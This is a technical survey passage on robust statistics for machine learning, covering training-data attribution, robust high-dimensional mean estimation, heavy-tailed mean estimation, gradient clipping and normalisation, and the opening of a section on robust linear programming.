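The gradient ∇ℓ(θ, z) measures how the example z pulls on the parameters, and H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, corresponds to E[ψ′].

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum at which H is invertible. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) notes that neural networks usually don't meet this assumption. H is also too large to compute, with 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters, so practical methods approximate it.

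Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, did not use H. They differentiated the final loss backwards through every step of training, which gives the exact derivative with respect to each example's weight. To test the method, they removed random 1% subsets of the data, retrained, and compared the predicted losses with the actual ones. For a small image classifier the rank correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. For fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate when they removed up to 20% of the data, as one would expect of a derivative. Each query takes as much computation as three to five training runs, although Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, found ways to share that computation across many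 queries.

These near-perfect results do not carry over to long training runs from scratch. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to an 86-million-parameter model learning arithmetic over 30,518 steps. The running derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and 45% of the scores overflowed. Clipping prevented the overflow, but the scores' correlation with retraining was then only 0.17–0.22. Over windows of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlation was 0.86–0.99.

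Even the accurate scores applied only to one run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser, the new ranking of individual blocks of text had almost no correlation with the old one. Patterns across whole types of data recurred, however, so attribution at that level seems much safer than naming single documents.

Less compute-intensive attribution methods that follow the course of training often assume a simpler optimiser than the one developers use. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) corrected this assumption in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* and measured how well the attribution scores predicted the effect of leaving an example out of one training step. The correlation rose from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84 for GPT-2, and from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67 for Llama 3.2-1B, depending on the learning rate.

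Two accurate methods of estimating influence can disagree because they measure different effects. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two rankings of examples for a simple classifier for which influence can be computed accurately. The ranking by the effect of one extra training step was nearly uncorrelated with the ranking by the effect of re-optimising the whole model.

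Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether high-scoring examples are relevant to the output. They trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that contain a given grammatical pattern or fact, and kept the queries that only the model trained on all the sentences got right. They then measured what share of the ten highest-scoring sentences came from the removed set. With the best method, the share was 86% for phrases such as "there are few cars", but 30% for reflexives such as "himself", which a plain keyword search found every time. For facts it was at most 35%.

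Low shares only partly reflect error, since other sentences can help too. For facts in a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. Still, Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken scores could lead to paying authors unfairly or removing the wrong data.

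## Why do classical robust estimators fail in high dimensions, and what replaces them?

At 5% contamination, the median of normal data misses the centre by at most 0.066 standard deviations. But data in machine learning usually have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and an error of 0.066 in each of d coordinates adds up to a distance of 0.066√d, which is 6.6 when d = 10,000. Until 2016, every robust estimator that could be computed in reasonable time had a worst-case error that grew in proportion to √d. The estimators without this flaw took time exponential in d to compute.

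### Outliers of ordinary length

Suppose the inliers are standard normal in d = 10,000 dimensions and a fraction ε = 5% of the data are outliers. An inlier's squared length is the sum of 10,000 squared coordinates that average 1, so its length is close to √d = 100, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. An adversary puts all the outliers at distance 100 from the true mean, in the same direction. They are as far out as a typical inlier, so a rule that discards distant points cannot remove them without also discarding much of the good data. The outliers move the sample mean by 0.05 × 100 = 5.

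The obvious generalisations of the median do no better than the mean. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately. If the outliers lie on the diagonal, each of their coordinates is 1, an unremarkable value, but they shift each of the 10,000 medians by 0.066. This gives a total error of 6.6, which is larger than the mean's.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Every data point pulls on it with the same force, however far away it is. The inliers' pulls come from all directions and nearly cancel. If the estimate moves a distance t towards the outliers, each inlier pulls it back with a force of only about t/100, so the pulls balance when

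0.95 × t/100 ≈ 0.05

which gives an error of about 5.3. For both medians, Diakonikolas and Kane put the worst error at the order of ε√d. Their breakdown points are nevertheless about 50% in any dimension.

### The Tukey median is accurate but too slow

In the 1970s John Tukey proposed a different generalisation of the median. Any flat plane through a candidate point cuts the data in two, and the point's depth is the smallest share of the data that any such plane leaves on one side. The Tukey median is the deepest point, which in one dimension is the ordinary median.

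The Tukey median's error does not depend on d. Every cut through the true mean leaves at least half of the inliers on each side, so the true mean has a depth of at least 0.95/2 = 0.475. For a point at distance r from the true mean, consider the cut through it at right angles to the line joining them. The far side holds a share Φ(−r) of the inliers and at most all of the outliers, so the point's depth is at most 0.95Φ(−r) + 0.05. The Tukey median is at least as deep as the true mean, so its bound must be at least 0.475, which requires r to be at most 0.13. With plenty of data, the Tukey median is therefore off by no more than 0.13, while the sample mean is off by 5.

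Computing it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm has a running time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. A related method described by Diakonikolas and Kane takes the one-dimensional median along a fine net of directions and combines the results. In d dimensions, the net needs on the order of 2^d directions, a number with about 3,000 digits when d is 10,000. Faster approximations exist, but they get worse as the dimension rises.

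### Harmful outliers raise the variance

It isn't necessary to find every outlier. Outliers scattered at distance 100 in random directions nearly cancel and hardly move the mean. To move it far, they must lie on the same side, and this stretches the data in that direction. In the example, the variance in the direction of the outliers rises from 1 to

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 100² ≈ 476

The sample's variance is the sum of the inliers' own variance and a term that comes from the distance between the inliers and the outliers. A statistician can compute this variance without knowing which points are outliers. In a clean sample of four million points, the largest variance in any direction would be about 1.1.

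To make this a theorem, one needs a condition on the inliers. Diakonikolas and Kane call a set of inliers with true mean μ (ε, δ)-stable if, for every unit vector v and after the deletion of any share of points up to ε, the remaining points satisfy

|average of v·(x − μ)| ≤ δ

|average of (v·(x − μ))² − 1| ≤ δ²/ε

The condition allows for deletions because the strong adversary may remove inliers as well as add outliers. For a very large normal sample and ε = 5%, the condition holds with δ = 0.11. Deleting the top 5% of points in some direction moves the mean by 0.109, and deleting the 5% furthest from the mean, counting both sides, lowers the variance to 0.76. In general, δ is of order ε√log(1/ε) for normal data and of order √ε for data with bounded covariance.

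The resulting lemma applies to a data set in which a fraction ε of the points are outliers and the inliers form a stable set. If the variance is at most 1 + λ in every direction, the sample mean is within a constant times δ + √(ελ) of μ.

The proof splits the variance as in the example. Let g be the distance between the mean of the outliers and the mean of the remaining inliers. In the direction from one to the other, the variance of all the data is at least

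(1−ε)(1 − δ²/ε) + ε(1−ε)g²

Since this cannot exceed 1 + λ, g is at most of order δ/ε + √(λ/ε). The outliers move the mean by εg, which is at most of order δ + √(ελ), and the deleted inliers move it by at most δ more. With unlimited normal data, ε = 5% and no variance above 1.1, the outliers can shift the mean by 0.14 and the deletions by 0.11, so it is within about 0.25 of the true mean.

Outliers can raise the variance without moving the mean, as when equal numbers lie on opposite sides of the centre, but removing them does no harm.

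### The filter algorithm

The lemma suggests an algorithm that removes points until no direction has an abnormal variance:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining points.
2. Find the top eigenvector v of the covariance matrix, which is the direction of largest variance. If the variance along v is below a set threshold, stop and return the mean.
3. Give each point the score (v·(x − mean))², its squared distance from the mean along v.
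4. Remove points with high scores and return to step 1.

In the example, v points at the outliers and the mean has moved 5 units towards them. Each outlier scores 95², or 9,025, while the average inlier scores about 26, so one round removes all the outliers. If an adversary places the outliers closer in, some will overlap with the inliers' tails, and the filter will remove some inliers too. But outliers that lie in the tails of normally distributed data are only about √log(1/ε) standard deviations out, so they move the mean by roughly ε√log(1/ε).

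The choice of points in step 4 depends on the assumptions about the inliers. If the inliers are normal, the algorithm looks for a distance beyond which there are far more points than a normal tail allows, and removes every point beyond it. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that at least two thirds of the removed points are outliers. If the inliers are assumed only to have bounded covariance, there is no known tail to compare with. The algorithm then keeps the scores of the highest-scoring fraction ε of the points, sets the other scores to zero, and removes each point with a probability proportional to its score.

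This random version also removes at least as many outliers as inliers on average. The scores add up to n times the variance along v. Stability limits how much any small group of inliers can contribute to that total, so when the variance is well above normal, outliers must account for the excess and for at least half of the scores that count. The number of inliers lost plus the number of outliers still present starts at no more than 2εn, does not rise on average and cannot fall below zero, so with probability at least two thirds it never exceeds 6εn. In that case, the lemma applies to the points that remain when the algorithm stops.

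Several newer algorithms lower the weights of suspect points instead of deleting them. They look for weights, none above a fixed cap, that make the largest variance in any direction as small as possible. This problem is not convex because the centre moves with the weights, so a search might settle on a bad answer. Earlier work had shown that this can happen when the weights remove more than a third of the data, but not when they remove less. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2026) proves error bounds for four reweighting methods under the same limit, and its simulations showed the same threshold. Each step requires computing only one top eigenvector, and the methods don't require knowing how heavy the inliers' tails are.

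### How small the error can be

The table leaves out constant factors. Its second column gives the error that no algorithm can beat, and its third column gives the error that fast algorithms achieve against the strong adversary.

| Assumption about the inliers | Lower bound | Fast algorithms | Lower bound at ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, covariance I | ε | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.05 |
| Tails no heavier than normal, covariance I | ε√log(1/ε) | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.09 |
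| Bounded fourth moments, covariance I | ε^(3/4) | ε^(3/4) | 0.11 |
| Covariance at most σ²I | σ√ε | σ√ε | 0.22σ |

These errors do not depend on the dimension. The amount of data required does, but hardly more than it would without contamination. The first two rows require on the order of d/ε² points, or four million in the example, and the ordinary mean of clean data requires about as many to reach an error of ε.

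The first three rows apply only when the inliers' covariance is known. Oliveira and colleagues point out that when it is unknown, filtering and reweighting methods guarantee only the √ε rate, even if the inliers have light tails. For normal data, one can first estimate the covariance robustly, but this takes on the order of d²/ε² points, or 40 billion in the example.

### Origins and experiments

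Two groups independently found fast algorithms in 2016. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019; first presented in 2016) introduced the filter and a slower method based on convex programming. These two methods were the first fast algorithms whose error did not depend on the dimension d. Researchers studying classifiers trained on corrupted data had already used the top eigenvector to remove outliers, but their errors grew with the logarithm of d.

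*Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) estimates the mean by repeatedly halving the dimension. The algorithm first removes very distant points. The total variance then cannot be much larger than it should be, so the half of the directions with the least variance must have nearly normal variance, and the sample mean is accurate there. The algorithm repeats this on the other half until one dimension remains, where it takes the median. Its error in d dimensions has an extra factor of √log d, which is about 3 for d = 10,000. It took a couple of seconds on a laptop for 5,000 points in 500 dimensions.

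Such speed was new. In 1997 Huber had complained that none of the recent methods with high breakdown points seemed able to handle "a 2000 by 50 matrix or so". Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) quoted him in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* and tested the filter on normal data with 10% outliers in 100 to 400 dimensions. The errors of the mean, the geometric median and simple pruning grew with the dimension, whereas the filter was almost as accurate as the mean of the inliers alone. The filter first needed new thresholds, because with those from the theory it often removed no outliers. The new thresholds were tuned to discard a share of the data close to ε, so the user must roughly know ε.

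The same paper used real genetic data. An earlier study of about 1,400 Europeans had found that the two directions of greatest genetic variation reproduce the map of Europe. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues took a 20-dimensional version of the data and added artificial outliers, which destroyed the map. A version of the filter for covariances mostly restored it. But the filter also removed real people from the data, particularly those from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the data were from Turkey, and the algorithm has no way to distinguish a small group from a small number of errors. Because the outliers were artificial, the experiment is better evidence that the method runs on real inliers than that it copes with real errors.

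### Errors that fast algorithms seem unable to reach

For normal data, the table shows a gap between ε and ε√log(1/ε), and there is good evidence that no fast algorithm can close it. The evidence concerns statistical-query algorithms, which do not access individual data points. Such an algorithm submits a function with values between −1 and 1 and receives its average over the distribution, correct to within a tolerance τ. Estimating one such average from data takes about 1/τ² points. Statistical-query algorithms include the filter and most standard methods of machine learning.

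Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, proved limits for the whole class of statistical query algorithms. They take a standard normal distribution and alter it along one hidden direction without changing its first m moments in that direction. Queries about low moments then cannot detect the change, and a query aimed at a particular direction almost always misses the hidden one. An algorithm therefore needs either a number of queries exponential in a power of d or answers so accurate that estimating them from data would take d^(cm) points, for some constant c. An adversary who can both add and delete points can disguise a shifted normal distribution in this way.

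Under Huber's model, where the adversary can only add points, Diakonikolas and Kane report a polynomial-time algorithm with an error of order ε. The best possible error is of order ε whether or not the adversary can also delete inliers, so allowing deletions affects only how much computation is needed to achieve it.

This gap is minor in practice, since the factor √log(1/ε) is 1.7 at 5% contamination and 3.7 at one in a million. Other gaps are much wider. Suppose only k of the d coordinates of the mean are nonzero. Ignoring constants, about k log d points are enough to estimate the mean to a fixed accuracy, with or without contamination, but the known fast algorithms need about k² log d when the data are contaminated. For k = 20 and d = 10,000, that is 3,700 points instead of 180. Estimating the variance in every direction takes about d points, but under contamination the known fast algorithms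 need about d², which is 100 million instead of 10,000. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart proved that statistical-query algorithms cannot avoid either gap. Neither gap exists for clean data, so robustness here requires more data or more computing time.

These results do not cover every algorithm. Gaussian elimination, which solves systems of linear equations exactly, falls outside the class, though it fails once the equations contain errors. Researchers have since found similar limits for other broad classes of algorithm, which makes a general way around them less likely. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) extends this work to confidence sets when ε is unknown, and links the computational difficulty there to what is lost by not knowing ε.

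### When most of the data are bad

If fewer than half of the points are inliers, no algorithm can be sure to find the right mean, for the same reason that no sensible estimator has a breakdown point above 50%. For example, when only a tenth of the points are inliers, an adversary can arrange the rest into nine clusters that look just like the inliers.

List-decodable estimation relaxes the goal from one accurate estimate to a list of candidates, at least one of which must be close to the truth. If a share α of the data are inliers, the list usually has on the order of 1/α candidates. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) gave the first practical algorithm for means in high dimensions. Bad points that strongly bias the result also look different from the others, so the algorithm can separate them into their own cluster. A few trusted data points are then enough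 to choose from the list.

The method also does ordinary clustering. If the data form k equally large clusters, any of them could be the genuine data, so with α = 1/k the list must contain a point near every cluster's centre. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) presents algorithms fast enough for large data sets and mentions crowdsourcing as another use, since most respondents may be careless or malicious.

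The candidate means are only rough estimates. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), every earlier fast algorithm has an error of at least order √log(1/α) when the inliers are normal. If a tenth of the data are good (α = 0.1), that is about 1.5 standard deviations, whereas the errors in the table above are small fractions of a standard deviation.

### Weaker adversaries

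All these limits assume that outliers can be anything. Recent work asks what becomes possible when they cannot.

Sometimes the only corruption is missing data. People with depression, for example, are more likely to leave questionnaires incomplete. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas (2026), in *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination*, study an adversary who can delete each point with a probability of up to ε, chosen according to the point's value. For normal data, the error can be made as small as one likes, even when ε is above one half. If ε is 50%, deletions can change the ratio of two densities by at most a factor of 2. But the ratio of two normal densities with different centres grows without limit in the tails, so one can tell which centre is right from points far enough out.

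Points that far out are rare, so reaching an error η requires a sample size exponential in (log(1/(1−ε))/η)². Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas also proved that fast statistical-query algorithms need even more samples, roughly d raised to that quantity, and gave an algorithm that nearly matches this bound.

In another model, each outlier has an arbitrary centre but the same random noise as the inliers, as when a sensor points at the wrong object. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination*, show that here too the error can usually go to zero. Because the noise has a known distribution, Fourier analysis can separate it from the centres. The amount of data needed depends heavily on the shape of the noise. Halving the target error multiplies their bound by 16 for Laplace noise, which has a sharp peak, but raises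 the bound's main factor to the fourth power for normal noise. *Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the Laplace case and finds the same exponential growth for normal noise, even in one dimension.

A third line of work keeps arbitrary outliers but assumes that some sources are known to be cleaner than others. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, give each point its own probability of corruption. For data of bounded size, the best squared error is proportional to

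min over t of 1/N(t) + t²

where N(t) is the number of points with a corruption rate of at most t. Take 1,000 points with a rate of 1% and 9,000 with a rate of 20%. The clean source alone gives 0.0011, and all 10,000 points together give 0.0401, so it is better to ignore nine tenths of the data. In high dimensions the question is still partly open, because for normal data the upper and lower bounds on the squared error differ by a factor of √d.

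### Faster algorithms and corrected proofs

Even the filter can need too much memory for large problems, since a covariance matrix in 10,000 dimensions has 100 million entries. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, developed a filter that reads the data once and uses memory nearly proportional to the dimension d, where earlier methods needed memory proportional to d². But it needs about d times as many data points, so it suits an endless stream better than a fixed data set.

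When estimating means with few non-zero coordinates, the slowest step took time of order d⁴, where d is the dimension. Iakovidis and Pensia (2026), in *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation*, reduced this to about d² when the number of non-zero coordinates is very small compared with d. For d = 10,000, that is faster by a factor of 100 million, ignoring constants. They also found that earlier proofs had applied an inequality to distributions for which it does not hold, so the claimed guarantees had been proved for normal inliers but not for the wider class with similarly light tails. They supplied the missing proof.

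Researchers in this field have also begun to use AI to work on proofs. For *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026), the researchers used OpenAI's tools to refine arguments and verify the constants in some proofs, and evaluated the suggestions themselves.

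## What if the data are heavy-tailed rather than corrupted?

A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, as with incomes or insurance claims. These values are genuine, so they belong in the average. The task is to estimate the mean μ from n independent, uncorrupted points, assuming only that the standard deviation σ is finite.

### Why the sample mean is unreliable

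The mean squared error of the sample mean is σ²/n whatever the distribution. Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, notes that no estimator has a better worst case by this measure if normal distributions are among the possibilities. The picture changes when one asks how large the error can be in an unlucky sample. Let δ be the probability of failure that the user will accept. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that, with probability at least 1−δ,

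|sample mean − μ| ≤ σ/√(nδ)

For normal data the bound is much smaller, about σ√(2 log(2/δ)/n), where log is the natural logarithm. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.001, Chebyshev's bound is 0.32σ and the normal bound is 0.039σ.

Chebyshev's bound is nearly the best possible for the sample mean. Suppose a quantity with standard deviation σ is zero except one time in ten million, when it is 3,162σ above or below zero with equal probability. About one in 1,000 samples of 10,000 points contains such a value, which moves the sample mean by 0.32σ.

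Small values of δ matter when a learner makes many estimates at once. To compare 1,000 models with a total failure probability of 1%, the learner usually divides that 1% equally among the estimates, which gives each a δ of 0.00001.

### Median of means

The median-of-means estimator, which dates from the 1980s, has three steps:

1. Split the n points into k groups of equal size.
2. Compute the mean of each group.
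3. Report the median of the k means.

Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, give a short proof that it works. Each group has m = n/k points, so by Chebyshev's inequality its mean lies within 2σ/√m of μ with probability at least 3/4. The median can be further away only if at least half of the group means are. Since each is that far off with probability at most 1/4, Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability of this at no more than e^(−k/8). Setting k to 8 log(1/δ), rounded up, gives

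|estimate − μ| ≤ σ√(32 log(1/δ)/n)

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.001, median of means uses 56 groups and has an error of at most 0.15σ, less than half of Chebyshev's 0.32σ. In the example above, the extreme value spoils only one of the 56 group means, so the median stays at zero. At δ = 0.000001, the bounds are 0.21σ for median of means and 10σ for Chebyshev. But because of the constant 32, the median-of-means bound is smaller than Chebyshev's only when δ is below about 0.6%, whatever the sample size.

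An estimator is called sub-Gaussian if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error is at most a constant times σ√(log(1/δ)/n), the rate the sample mean achieves on normal data. No estimator has a better rate for all distributions with finite variance. To prove this, Lugosi and Mendelson take two distributions that are almost always zero, one with rare positive values and the other with equally rare negative ones. A sample of only zeros could have come from either distribution, so any estimate based on it is wrong for at least one of them.

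The user must choose δ in advance because it determines the number of groups. Lugosi and Mendelson show that this is unavoidable, since no single estimator is sub-Gaussian at very different values of δ for every distribution with finite variance.

Median of means also works when the variance is infinite, but its error shrinks more slowly as the sample size n grows. If only moments up to some order α between 1 and 2 are finite, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−(α−1)/α), which is again the best possible rate. For α = 1.5 this is n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times when the variance is finite.

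### Catoni's estimator

Catoni's solution was an M-estimator. It is the θ that solves

Σᵢ ψ(s(xᵢ − θ)) = 0

where ψ(t) = log(1 + t + t²/2) for positive t, with the same values and a minus sign for negative t. The pull of an observation grows only logarithmically with its distance. This ψ suits the proof because e^ψ(t) is never more than 1 + t + t²/2, and the average of that expression depends only on the mean and the variance.

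The scale s makes this estimator very different from Huber's. The usual Huber threshold is 1.345σ, which limits the effect of many genuine points and biases the estimate if the distribution is lopsided. Catoni's ψ is close to a straight line up to a distance of about 1/s = σ√(n/(2 log(2/δ))), or 26σ in the example. This distance grows with the sample size, so the bias disappears as the sample grows. The value at 3,162σ has a pull of about 9, instead of the 123 it would have if ψ were a straight line, and moves the estimate by 0.023σ.

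For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.001, Catoni's error bound is 0.039σ, about the same as the bound for the sample mean on normal data. Catoni's bound has the best possible leading constant, but the user must know σ or a good upper limit on it. A trimmed mean can also be sub-Gaussian, provided the trimmed share shrinks in proportion to log(1/δ)/n.

### Many dimensions

Take d = 100 uncorrelated coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and again n = 10,000 and δ = 0.001. On normal data the sample mean is within

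√(d/n) + √(2 log(1/δ)/n)

of the true mean, which is 0.14. If the data may have heavy tails, the best guarantee for the sample mean is √(d/(δn)), or 3.2.

The obvious remedy is to take the geometric median of the group means. Its error is of order √(d log(1/δ)/n), so log(1/δ) multiplies the dimension instead of adding to it. Lugosi and Mendelson found the first estimator that avoids this, using a tournament between points. A point a beats a point b if more than half of the group means lie closer to a than to b. With probability 1−δ, the true mean beats every point beyond a certain distance from it. The estimator picks the point for which the farthest rival it fails to beat is as close as possible.

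Their theorem has the right rate but huge constants, 960 and 240, because they wanted the proof to be easy to follow. In the example, it guarantees an error of at most 96, far worse than the 3.2 for the sample mean.

Computing the tournament's winner seems to take time exponential in d, because the half of the group means that determines the outcome may differ in each direction. Hopkins (2018), in *Mean Estimation with Sub-Gaussian Rates in Polynomial Time*, replaced the search with a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem solvable in polynomial time. Cherapanamjeri and Flammarion (2019), in *Fast Mean Estimation with Sub-Gaussian Rates*, cut the time to order n⁴ + n²d, which is still about 10¹⁶ operations for 10,000 points.

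### One algorithm for both problems

A more practical answer came from work on corrupted data. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2021) observe in *Robust regression with covariate filtering* that the extreme points of a heavy-tailed sample resemble outliers produced by chance rather than by an adversary.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2021), in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, proved a theorem that makes this resemblance precise. With probability 1−δ, all but a few points of a heavy-tailed sample satisfy the stability condition on which the filter algorithm relies. The number of exceptions is of order log(1/δ) whatever the sample size, and log(1/δ) is only about 7 for δ = 0.001. The filter can treat these points as outliers, and its error is then sub-Gaussian apart from a factor of at most √log d on one term. If an adversary has also corrupted a share ε of the data,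 the same algorithm still works, and its error rises by the unavoidable σ√ε.

Splitting the points into groups and filtering the group averages removes the extra factor. However, the error then stays at order √ε even when the inliers are normally distributed, whereas filtering the raw data achieves order ε√log(1/ε) in that case.

Huber regression fails when a single input is extreme, but Pensia and colleagues proved that filtering the inputs first makes it nearly optimal against both heavy tails and corruption. Their strongest result assumes that the covariance of the inputs is known. Das and Batra (2026), in *Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption*, address the harder problem of recovering a signal from squared measurements. They truncate large values and then filter. The truncation level needs care, because too much truncation distorts the distribution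 and too little weakens the filter.

### Gradient clipping

Most large models learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant. At each step, the training program computes the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of examples and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. The batch gradient g estimates the gradient of the risk, so each step involves a mean estimation problem.

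Gradient clipping shortens g if its length exceeds a threshold λ:

clip(g) = g × min(1, λ/‖g‖)

When a model has a single parameter, clipping its gradient at threshold λ is the same as applying Huber's ψ with k = λ. Researchers introduced clipping to stop gradients from exploding in recurrent neural networks, and developers later used it to train GPT-3 and LLaMA.

How much protection clipping gives against bad examples depends on what the program clips. In the earlier regression example with five good points and one bad one, Huber regression gave a slope of 0.0015 instead of 1, because it caps the residual but not the input. Clipping each point's whole gradient at 1 caps both, and the slope becomes 0.98. Clipping the average gradient of all six points changes only the length of each step, so descent still ends at the least-squares slope of 0.0055. Training programs usually clip the average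 over a batch. This limits the damage from an unusual batch, but a bad example can still determine the direction of the step. (Averaging gradients robustly across machines is a matter for a later section.)

Even clipping each example's gradient separately does not protect a classifier from wrong labels. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) showed in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* that, for linear models, this clipping amounts to replacing the logistic loss with a Huber-like version that becomes linear for badly misclassified examples. This loss is still convex and unbounded. They proved that for any clipping threshold there is linearly separable data on which random label flips make the linear classifier that minimises this loss no better than guessing.

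Their remedy was to clip only part of the gradient. If p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, the usual loss is −log p, which has no limit as p approaches zero. Below p = 1/τ, for a chosen τ above 1, they replace it with

−τp + log τ + 1

With τ = 2, no example can have a loss above 1.69. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022) later limited the loss too, by bounding the scores from which a model computes its probabilities. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, this raised accuracy from 68.36% to 86.60% when the wrong labels depended on the image.

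### What clipping guarantees

The case for clipping is stronger when the gradients are noisy but genuine. In *Weak-L^α Noise, Strong Guarantees* (Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues, 2026), the noise exceeds any size u with probability at most (σ/u)^α. Here σ is a measure of scale, and a smaller tail index α means heavier tails. If the true gradient is no longer than λ/2 and α is below 2, clipping has these effects:

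- The bias is at most of order σ^α/λ^(α−1).
- The mean squared error is at most of order σ^α λ^(2−α).

For α = 1.5, quadrupling the threshold halves the first bound and doubles the second. The best threshold therefore grows in proportion to K^(1/α), where K is the planned number of steps. For smooth convex problems, the error due to noise then shrinks as K^(−(α−1)/α) with high probability, up to logarithmic factors. This is the rate for estimating a mean from K points with the same tail index. Without clipping, SGD may fail altogether when the variance is infinite.

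In practice, unlike in this theory, the loss of a neural network is not convex and developers usually keep the clipping threshold λ fixed. Nekrasova and colleagues prove that with a fixed threshold the clipping bias never goes away, so some error can remain however long training lasts.

### Is heavy-tailed noise the reason clipping helps?

*Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* (Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues, 2019) presented evidence that heavy-tailed gradient noise is one reason plain SGD performs poorly on attention models, which include today's language models. A method that clips each gradient coordinate separately, with a threshold that adapts during training, performed better on the language model BERT.

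Other researchers doubt that noise is the main cause. *Why Gradient Clipping Accelerates Training*, from 2020, offers an explanation that doesn't involve noise. The steepness of a network's loss can change abruptly during training, so a fixed step size small enough for the places where this happens is too small elsewhere. Under a condition that allows for such changes, clipped and normalised gradient descent can be arbitrarily faster than gradient descent with a fixed step size. In 2023, Frederik Kunstner and colleagues concluded that noise does not explain most of the advantage that Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, has over SGD on attention models. They concluded that Adam's similarity to sign descent, which uses only the sign of each coordinate of the gradient, might explain it.

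Recent work has moved from clipping towards normalisation, which gives every step the same length. Muon, an optimiser used to train the language models Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4, does this for whole weight matrices. It averages recent gradients and makes the average's singular values (its strengths in different directions) roughly equal, so a huge gradient cannot cause a huge step.

*Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (Hübler, Pethick and Sra, 2026) proves that an idealised Muon converges at the best possible rate under heavy-tailed noise, for its own measure of convergence. For a tail index of 1.5 and 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, the paper's upper bound on the number of samples needed is about a million times smaller than the bound implied by existing results for ordinary normalised descent. This compares two upper bounds, so the real advantage may be much smaller.

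They also trained a 70-million-parameter language model with nine kinds of normalisation. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 40.2 with ordinary normalisation, 34.5 with one closer to Muon's and 33.3 with Muon's own. It levelled off roughly where the theory predicts for a tail index of 1.5. This is indirect evidence of heavy tails, from one small model and one data set. Since all nine methods normalise their steps, the experiment does not measure how much normalising helps compared with not normalising.

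*Why is Normalization Preferred?* (Fang, Demmel and Lavaei, 2026) compares clipping and normalisation in optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each coordinate according to recent gradients. The rescaling depends on the same random data as the gradient, which can bias the step. Suppose a gradient is 4 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, so its average is 0.25. Dividing each value by its own size gives an average of −0.5, which has the wrong sign, and clipping the rescaled values at any threshold above 1 leaves them unchanged. Fang and colleagues prove that clipped steps may never converge in the worst case. Normalised steps converge if they use a running average of gradients and the rescaling is not too uneven across directions.

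The theorem concerns clipping after Adam rescales the gradient, but common training programs clip before that step, so the theorem does not show that standard practice is unsafe. Fang and colleagues also argue, more simply, that normalisation is preferable because it has no threshold to tune.

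## How does robust optimisation protect a decision against uncertain data?

The methods so far use data to estimate something. In an optimisation problem, the data appear in the constraints on a decision, such as how much steel a bar needs or how much demand a factory must meet. A small error in these numbers can make the plan calculated to be best impossible to carry out.

### The NETLIB study

A linear program minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, examined 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public library that developers use to test solvers. They treated simple fractions and all coefficients of equality constraints as exact. They assumed that the remaining coefficients, such as −8.598819, were measurements or forecasts accurate to three or four digits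 at best.

They solved each problem in the usual way and then changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01%. In 13 of the 90 problems, the solution violated some constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side. In six of these the violation exceeded 100%, and in one, PILOT4, it reached 210,000%.

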